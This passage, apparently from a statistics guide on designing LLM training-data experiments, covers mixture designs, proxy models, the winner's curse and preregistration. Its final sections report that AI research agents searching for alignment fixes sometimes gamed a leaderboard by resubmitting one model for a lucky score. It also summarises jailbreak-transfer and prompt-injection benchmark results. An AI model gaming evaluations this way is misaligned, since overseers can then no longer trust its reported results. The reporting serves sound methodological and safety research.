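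Mao and Du then asked whether choosing the mixes better would have reduced the number of runs needed. They constructed *I-optimal* designs, which minimise the average uncertainty of the model's predictions over all possible mixes, and balanced them to suit both the linear and the pairwise model. These designs consist mainly of single domains and equal blends of two, like the six data sets in the example above. RegMix had drawn its mixes at random, and most of them contained small shares of many domains.

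In a simulation, Mao and Du removed about 25% of the original 512 runs, and these designs still ranked 64 held-out mixes as well as the full set did. That saving is small given that random designs of the same size had an average prediction variance 12 to 14 times as high. Precise predictions at the extremes, such as training on patents alone, probably do little to help rank the blends a developer would consider.

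The simulation also favours the new designs because Mao and Du generated its results from their own fitted model plus random noise, which guaranteed that the assumption behind the designs held. They did not train any models on the optimal mixes.

### A linear model for 288 domains

With finer categories, a pairwise model has too many coefficients to estimate. For 288 domains, it would need 41,616. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) leaves out the interactions and estimates one coefficient per domain.

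They argue that earlier methods needed complicated models because their trial mixes were poorly chosen. Random mixes of hundreds of domains tend to stay close to the natural proportions of the corpus, because more extreme mixes need more text from some domains than those domains can supply. When every domain's share is nearly constant, the outcome hardly varies, and noise hides the effects. Each domain's effect is easier to estimate when its share differs widely between mixes.

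LinMix therefore sets nearly every domain either to zero or to its upper limit, which is about six times its natural share. It shuffles the domains and fills each to its limit until the budget runs out, then reverses the order for the next run so that the two mixes share few domains. After training the trial models, it fits the linear model and fills the final mix with the highest-scoring domains.

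With 24 domains, random mixes and LinMix both gave good predictions. With 288 domains and 1,024 trial models, predictions from random mixes had a correlation of at most 0.39 with the results, and LinMix predicted better with half as many runs. Baniecki and colleagues also trained 1-billion-parameter models on the recommended mixes. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the 288-domain LinMix model scored 61.5%, compared with 55.0% for the best earlier method and 54.1% for the natural mix. With 24 domains, LinMix led the best earlier method by only 0.5 points. Each score comes from one training run, so the smaller lead means little, but chance could not easily explain the larger one unless the run-to-run standard deviation, σ, were above 2 points.

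LinMix assumes that a token from a given domain has the same value regardless of how much of that domain the mix contains or what else is in it. Mao and Du allow for interactions between pairs of domains and for diminishing returns, but assume that a quadratic surface still fits when training uses only one domain. Both approaches can be adequate within their own ranges. A curved surface is nearly flat over a small region, and LinMix's limits keep most domains below a few percent. Even in Mao and Du's data, the linear terms alone ranked the held-out mixes with correlations of about 0.9.

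A good linear fit in LinMix is weak evidence against diminishing returns, because a domain that is only ever absent or at its limit has two levels, and a straight line fits any two points. Baniecki and colleagues offer an adjustment for diminishing returns, but researchers have to choose its strength because the trial runs don't determine it. On HellaSwag with 24 domains, the adjustment improved the final model.

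For instruction tuning, the decision to include pairwise terms should depend on the number of data sources. A team blending three or four sources can do enough training runs to estimate these terms, but a team that has sorted its pool into hundreds of topics would have too many pairs to estimate.

### Running the experiment in stages

A common plan is to screen many factors with few runs and then retest the ones that pass. Eight cells can screen seven properties at resolution III. With two runs per cell, the standard error of a main effect is 0.45 points in the 32-run example. If the team keeps every property whose estimate exceeds 0.45, a property with a true effect of 1 point passes 89% of the time and one with no effect passes 16% of the time. The team can then use the remaining 16 runs for a full factorial on the properties it kept, which separates their main effects from their interactions.

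When a team compares separate methods, dropping the weakest after a first stage frees runs for the rest. Dropping a factor from a factorial doesn't, because every run already counts towards every main effect. In the second stage, a true 1-point effect would reach significance on the new runs alone only a little more than half the time, compared with about 85% if all 32 runs had gone into one eight-cell experiment. Pooling the stages recovers the precision, but the first-stage estimates for the remaining factors are too high on average, because factors were more likely to be kept if chance had raised their estimates.

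Staging is worthwhile when the first results change what the team does next. They may show that σ is twice the planned value or that one cell trains badly, or they may point to the aliased pair that the second half of the design should separate. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* shows that its results still hold when a team runs the parts of a full design in separate stages, provided that the team plans the stages in advance and outcomes don't depend on the stage. Changing the judge's version between stages would break the second condition. The team can avoid this by keeping the first models' answers and grading everything together at the end.

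Mixture studies could also use the first runs to choose later ones, testing the mixes whose results are still most uncertain. Mao and Du choose all their mixes in advance and leave adaptive versions to future work, as do Baniecki and colleagues.

### Small trial models

Using small models makes designs with many runs practical. In LinMix, training a 30-million-parameter trial model took 0.2 GPU-hours and training a 1-billion-parameter target model took 233, so one target run uses as much compute as nearly 1,200 trials. Small models are a useful substitute only if they rank recipes in the same order as the large one. If the order changes, recipe and model size interact, and a study at one size cannot detect that interaction.

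Mao and Du's pairwise model, fitted to models with 1 million parameters, ranked 64 mixes at 1 billion parameters with a correlation of 0.975. LinMix's fit to 30-million-parameter models ranked results at 60 and 100 million parameters with correlations of at least 0.95. These correlations are high, but they cover mixes that differ widely, and a developer has to choose among the best few. Mao and Du's model still put 6% of all pairs in the wrong order, and mistakes are most likely between mixes that perform almost equally well.

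Small models may also be unable to do the task. For code and mathematics, Baniecki and colleagues used trial models with 100 million parameters instead of 30 million, and scored them by how well they predicted the text of correct answers. The mix that RegMix recommended for GSM8K still produced a 4-billion-parameter model that solved 13.5% of the problems, compared with 21.4% for the natural mix. The trial mixes, the regression or the change of scale could explain the gap, and both results again come from single runs.

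Such reversals can happen more easily in instruction tuning. A small model may gain nothing from complex requests that it cannot learn to answer, and the ranking of recipes on a small model can depend on the learning rate. Mao and Du suggest making model size a separate factor in the design. In the 32-run example, a team could run all eight cells on a small model and repeat the all-average and all-high cells at full size. Those two cells would show whether the combined gain holds at full size, but not which property produces it.

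## Picking the best of many recipes

When trial models take little compute to train, a team can try many recipes. The team then usually picks the one with the highest score and reports that score as the recipe's performance. The reported figure is too high on average, because a lucky run makes a recipe more likely to come first. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

### How much of the winner's lead is luck

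Suppose a team trains eight recipes once each, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation σ of 0.9 points. All eight recipes have the same expected score μ, so their results differ only by chance. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected value of the highest of K scores is μ + κσ, where κ depends only on K.

| Recipes tried (K) | κ | Expected excess of the best score over μ (points) |
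|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.0 |
| 150 | 2.65 | 2.4 |

When a team picks the best of eight recipes, luck alone produces a gain larger than the 1 point that Xia and colleagues treated as substantial. If the team also trains a random baseline that is just as good as the recipes, the probability that at least one recipe beats it is 8/9, because each of the nine runs is equally likely to score highest.

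Real recipes differ, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates that part with the breeder's equation, which geneticists use to predict how much of the advantage of selected parents will appear in their offspring. If the recipes' true scores have variance τ², the genuine share of the winner's lead over the average recipe is, in expectation, the reliability of a single run:

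h = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

With τ = 0.5 and σ = 0.9, h is 0.24. The best of eight recipes will then score about 1.5 points above the average recipe, but only about 0.35 points of that lead will be real. Picking the winner is still sensible, since it is probably better than a recipe chosen at random, but reporting a 1.5-point gain would overstate its advantage.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured the bias across 11 open-weight models and found that the tuned winner's own score consistently overestimated its performance. A confidence interval did not help, because it was centred on the same inflated score.

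### Errors of size and sign

Selection can also distort a single comparison if researchers report a gain only when it is significant. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) describes two resulting errors. A *Type S* error is a significant estimate with the wrong sign. A *Type M* error is an error of magnitude. Gelman and Carlin measure it by the *exaggeration ratio*, which is the average size of significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect.

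Suppose a filter truly adds 0.5 points, σ is 0.9, and a team trains three runs per arm. The standard error of the difference is 0.9 × √(2/3), or 0.73 points, so an estimate is significant only if it is at least 1.44 points from zero. Even the smallest significant gain is therefore nearly three times the true one. If D is the true effect and s the standard error,

power = Φ(D/s − 1.96) + Φ(−D/s − 1.96),

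where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. The second term is the probability of a significant result in the wrong direction, and dividing it by the power gives the Type S error rate. The table applies these formulas to the filter, treating σ as known.

| Runs per arm | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 14% | 6.0 |
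| 3 | 10% | 4% | 3.6 |
| 10 | 24% | 0.3% | 2.0 |
| 25 | 50% | under 0.1% | 1.4 |
| 51 | 80% | under 0.1% | 1.1 |

The value of D has to come from outside the study. If the team with three runs per arm observed a gain of 1.6 points and used that as D, it would calculate a power of 59% and conclude that its experiment was reasonable. Gelman and Carlin illustrate the problem with a survey of 2,972 people. Among the most attractive parents, 56% of first-born children were girls, against 48% for the others (p = 0.015). Earlier research on births implied a true difference well under 1 percentage point. Even if it were 1 point, a significant result from this survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and overstate the difference eightfold on average.

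Some methodologists doubt that such calculations are useful. *Rethinking Type S and M Errors* argues that they help neither to design studies nor to interpret results. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, points out that Gelman himself sees their value as rhetorical. A team planning a new study can ignore the calculations and aim for high power, which makes both errors small. They are more useful to someone reading an existing small study.

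When journals and researchers favour positive results, a reader who sees only the successes can hardly tell a useful filter from a useless one by the size of the published gain. If the filter works and 100 teams test it with three runs per arm, about ten will find a significant gain, averaging 1.8 points. If the filter adds nothing, two or three teams will still find one, averaging 1.7 points. To tell the two cases apart, the reader would need to know how many teams had tried.

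### Choices that multiply the comparisons

A team can make many comparisons without noticing. Suppose it tries every combination of three quality metrics, two similarity thresholds for removing near-duplicates and two budgets, which takes 12 training runs. It saves each run at three checkpoints and scores every checkpoint on two benchmarks with two judges. That gives 144 scores, and the paper may compare just one of them with random selection. Choosing the best of 12 equally good runs raises the reported score by 1.5 points on average. Also choosing among each run's 12 scores raises it further, but not as far as choosing among 144 independent runs would, because scores from the same run tend to rise and fall together.

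Each choice may be defensible, and the researchers may not intend to mislead anyone. In DEITA, selection by InsTag tags looked like a success or a failure depending on the benchmark. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest where trials are cheap and many choices are defensible. Training runs are fairly expensive, but rescoring a finished model is not, so researchers can especially easily choose the benchmark, judge or checkpoint after seeing the results.

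Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, studied how much such choices matter by giving AI agents the same data and question but different personas. The agents often reached opposing conclusions, which tended to match their personas' beliefs. Miao and colleagues propose using agents to sample many plausible analyses, then showing where the published result falls among them. A data team could do the same by publishing all 144 of its scores.

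### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to train the winner and the baseline again with new seeds and report only the new runs, because the luck that made the recipe win cannot carry over to them. Averaging the winning run with three new ones would keep a quarter of the bias, or about 0.3 points in the example with eight equal recipes. Detecting a 1-point gain in the final comparison takes about 14 new runs of each recipe, or 28 in total, compared with nine for the search.

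A recipe that happens to suit the questions in MT-Bench will suit them again after retraining with new seeds, so the team also needs a held-out benchmark that played no part in the choice of recipe. Splitting one benchmark takes less work than writing another, but halving the number of questions makes the noise from the choice of questions about 1.4 times as large in each half. A held-out benchmark also loses its value if the team keeps adjusting the recipe in response to its results.

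The same principle can work without more training. Chang and colleagues tested whether the jailbreaks that work best on one model also work on others. They used half of a model's responses to pick the 10% of prompts it most often failed to refuse, and the other half to measure its failure rate on those prompts. A second fine-tuned copy of the same base model failed at 99.4% of that rate, and a model from another pretraining run of the same recipe failed at 93.1% of it. Without the split, the first model's measured rate would have been too high, making the others look safer by comparison.

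Correcting for multiple tests limits false positives. With eight independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about a third. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by eight, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.73 standard errors. Keeping 80% power then takes about 63% more runs per arm. The correction does not make the winner's score more accurate. With three runs per arm, only measured gains above 2.0 points would pass, so a true gain of half a point would pass only if it were overestimated at least fourfold.

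*Shrinkage* corrects the estimate itself. In a hierarchical model, each recipe's true score comes from a common distribution with mean m and variance τ². If every recipe has n runs, the estimate for recipe k is

m + h(ȳₖ − m), with h = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n),

where ȳₖ is the recipe's average score. In the example with τ = 0.5, a recipe that scored 1.5 points above the average from one run shrinks to a lead of 0.35. With three runs per recipe, h rises to 0.48. If the model is right, the estimate needs no further correction for having picked the winner.

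Shrinkage needs no further training if the team already knows σ, but it depends on τ², which is hard to estimate from a small study. With eight recipes and one run each, the estimate of τ² would have a standard error of about 0.57, more than twice the true value of 0.25. Shrinkage also pulls an exceptional recipe too far towards the others. When all recipes have the same number of runs, it leaves their order unchanged. For public leaderboards, *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) proposes adjusting scores for selection, reporting how often each model would occupy each rank, and grouping models into tiers. This is more accurate than naming a single winner because of a tiny lead, but less convenient for someone who has to choose one model.

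### What registered predictions reveal

Fixing the analysis in advance takes planning but no compute. Before running each test, Chang and colleagues registered their prediction, the main measure, and a rule for interpreting the result. Their appendix lists the outcomes, eleven changes they made after registration, and eleven analyses they chose after seeing the data.

Their main finding was that the pretraining seed influenced which jailbreaks work on a model about five times as much as the data recipe did. They had predicted that the recipe would matter at least as much as the seed, so readers have little reason to suspect that the researchers searched for an analysis that would confirm their expectations.

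Chang and colleagues narrowed their claim after another prediction failed. They had expected failure rates to correlate above 0.811 across models with the same base model but different safety data. That threshold was the average correlation for models from different pretraining runs of one recipe. The actual correlation was 0.558, so under a rule they had set beforehand, their conclusion applied only to models with the same safety training. Registering the prediction made its failure traceable, but the figure appears only in an appendix.

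The register also shows that a planned analysis can be wrong. Chang and colleagues predicted that jailbreak templates with similar success rates would often swap ranks between two pretraining runs, and at least twice as often as between two fine-tuned copies of one base model. The registered analysis gave swap rates of 58.5% and 18.6%, which met the prediction. They then realised that their grouping of the templates had inflated the first figure. A corrected analysis gave 43.4% and 29.3%, a ratio of 1.5, which is below the predicted minimum of two. They reported both results and labelled the second analysis as chosen after seeing the data, so readers can judge the reason for the change.

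Exploratory findings can become predictions for the next experiment. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed, then registered a prediction for a second repeat. They expected the correlation between models from the two repeats to be within 0.02 of the correlation between models from the first repeat and the original run. The two correlations differed by 0.011.

### Automated search by AI agents

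AI agents can now run the whole process of proposing a recipe, training a model on it and reading the score. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, agents spent a total of 800 hours on one such search, which cost about $18,000. Trying more candidates makes the search more likely to include a good one, but it also increases how much of the winner's score is due to luck.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, searched for ways to mitigate each of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent proposed a training objective and a training set, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks before trying again. Across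 all experiments, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

The best method for each failure came from roughly 150 scored candidates, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases its score upwards. The bias matters most when they compare the agents with people. Twenty-eight researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, about four per failure, and could not revise them after seeing results. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But if every method were equally good, the best of 150 single runs would lie 2.65σ above the mean, while the best of four ideas averaged over three seeds would lie only 0.6σ above it. The agents' actual advantage from luck is probably smaller, because later methods built on earlier ones and many were truly better.

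Fresh tests provide better evidence that the methods work. Each failure had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases. If the methods did nothing, that would happen about one time in a thousand. Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen ones with Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the result. Petri scores played no part in the selection, and the chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

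The advantage of the very top methods is less certain. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points on the leaderboard on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

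Moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top brought little or no improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks or the small models may limit further gains, or that returns diminish gradually. The winner's curse is another possible explanation, since a method that leads partly by luck should lose that part of its lead in a fresh test. Four methods tested on two failures are too few to decide between these explanations.

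A winning recipe can also score well because of features specific to one benchmark, and retraining with new seeds would not reveal this. When a team of agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark, but widened the gap by 11.9% on a second and closed only 2.0% of it on a third. Three larger searches for jailbreak defences scored 453 methods in total, and each search used one benchmark. The winners scored almost the same as the untrained model on average across the benchmarks that their own search had not used.

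The search rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's general abilities, but this check could reliably detect only drops of about 11 to 13 points. Scores on the instruction-following test IFEval fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five cases. Each drop was small enough to pass the check, but it is very unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. Only one of the 39 reached the top three of a leaderboard, and none became a reported result. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A researcher who trains several seeds and publishes the best is relying on chance in the same way.

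Evidence about how agents behave elsewhere is mixed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found in two case studies that agents dropped attractive claims in favour of negative results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that single-seed experiments and underpowered comparisons are widespread, and that typical systems keep no record of the comparisons they discard. *OmniScientist* (2026) instructs its agent to count every statistical test and correct for that number, but also to leave failed analyses out of the paper. Chen and colleagues' agents had to describe each method before training, and the system froze the description so that nobody could change it to fit the result.

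In a follow-up experiment on sycophancy, they limited the agents to ordinary supervised fine-tuning but let them construct any training data they liked without using a stronger model. The best method closed 4.5% of the gap, compared with 26.4% when the agents could also change the training objective. Allowing one extra mechanism, which keeps the model's responses close to those of a frozen copy of itself, raised the figure to 18.7%. Each figure is the best result of a single search on one small model. The large differences are probably due to the objective. The agents also did slightly better with unmodified public data (6.0%) than with data they made themselves, but that difference could easily be chance.

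Another search varied only the data. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 training sets on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. These scores come from the Petri audit that guided the search, so the model trained on the best set would probably score somewhat lower on a fresh audit.
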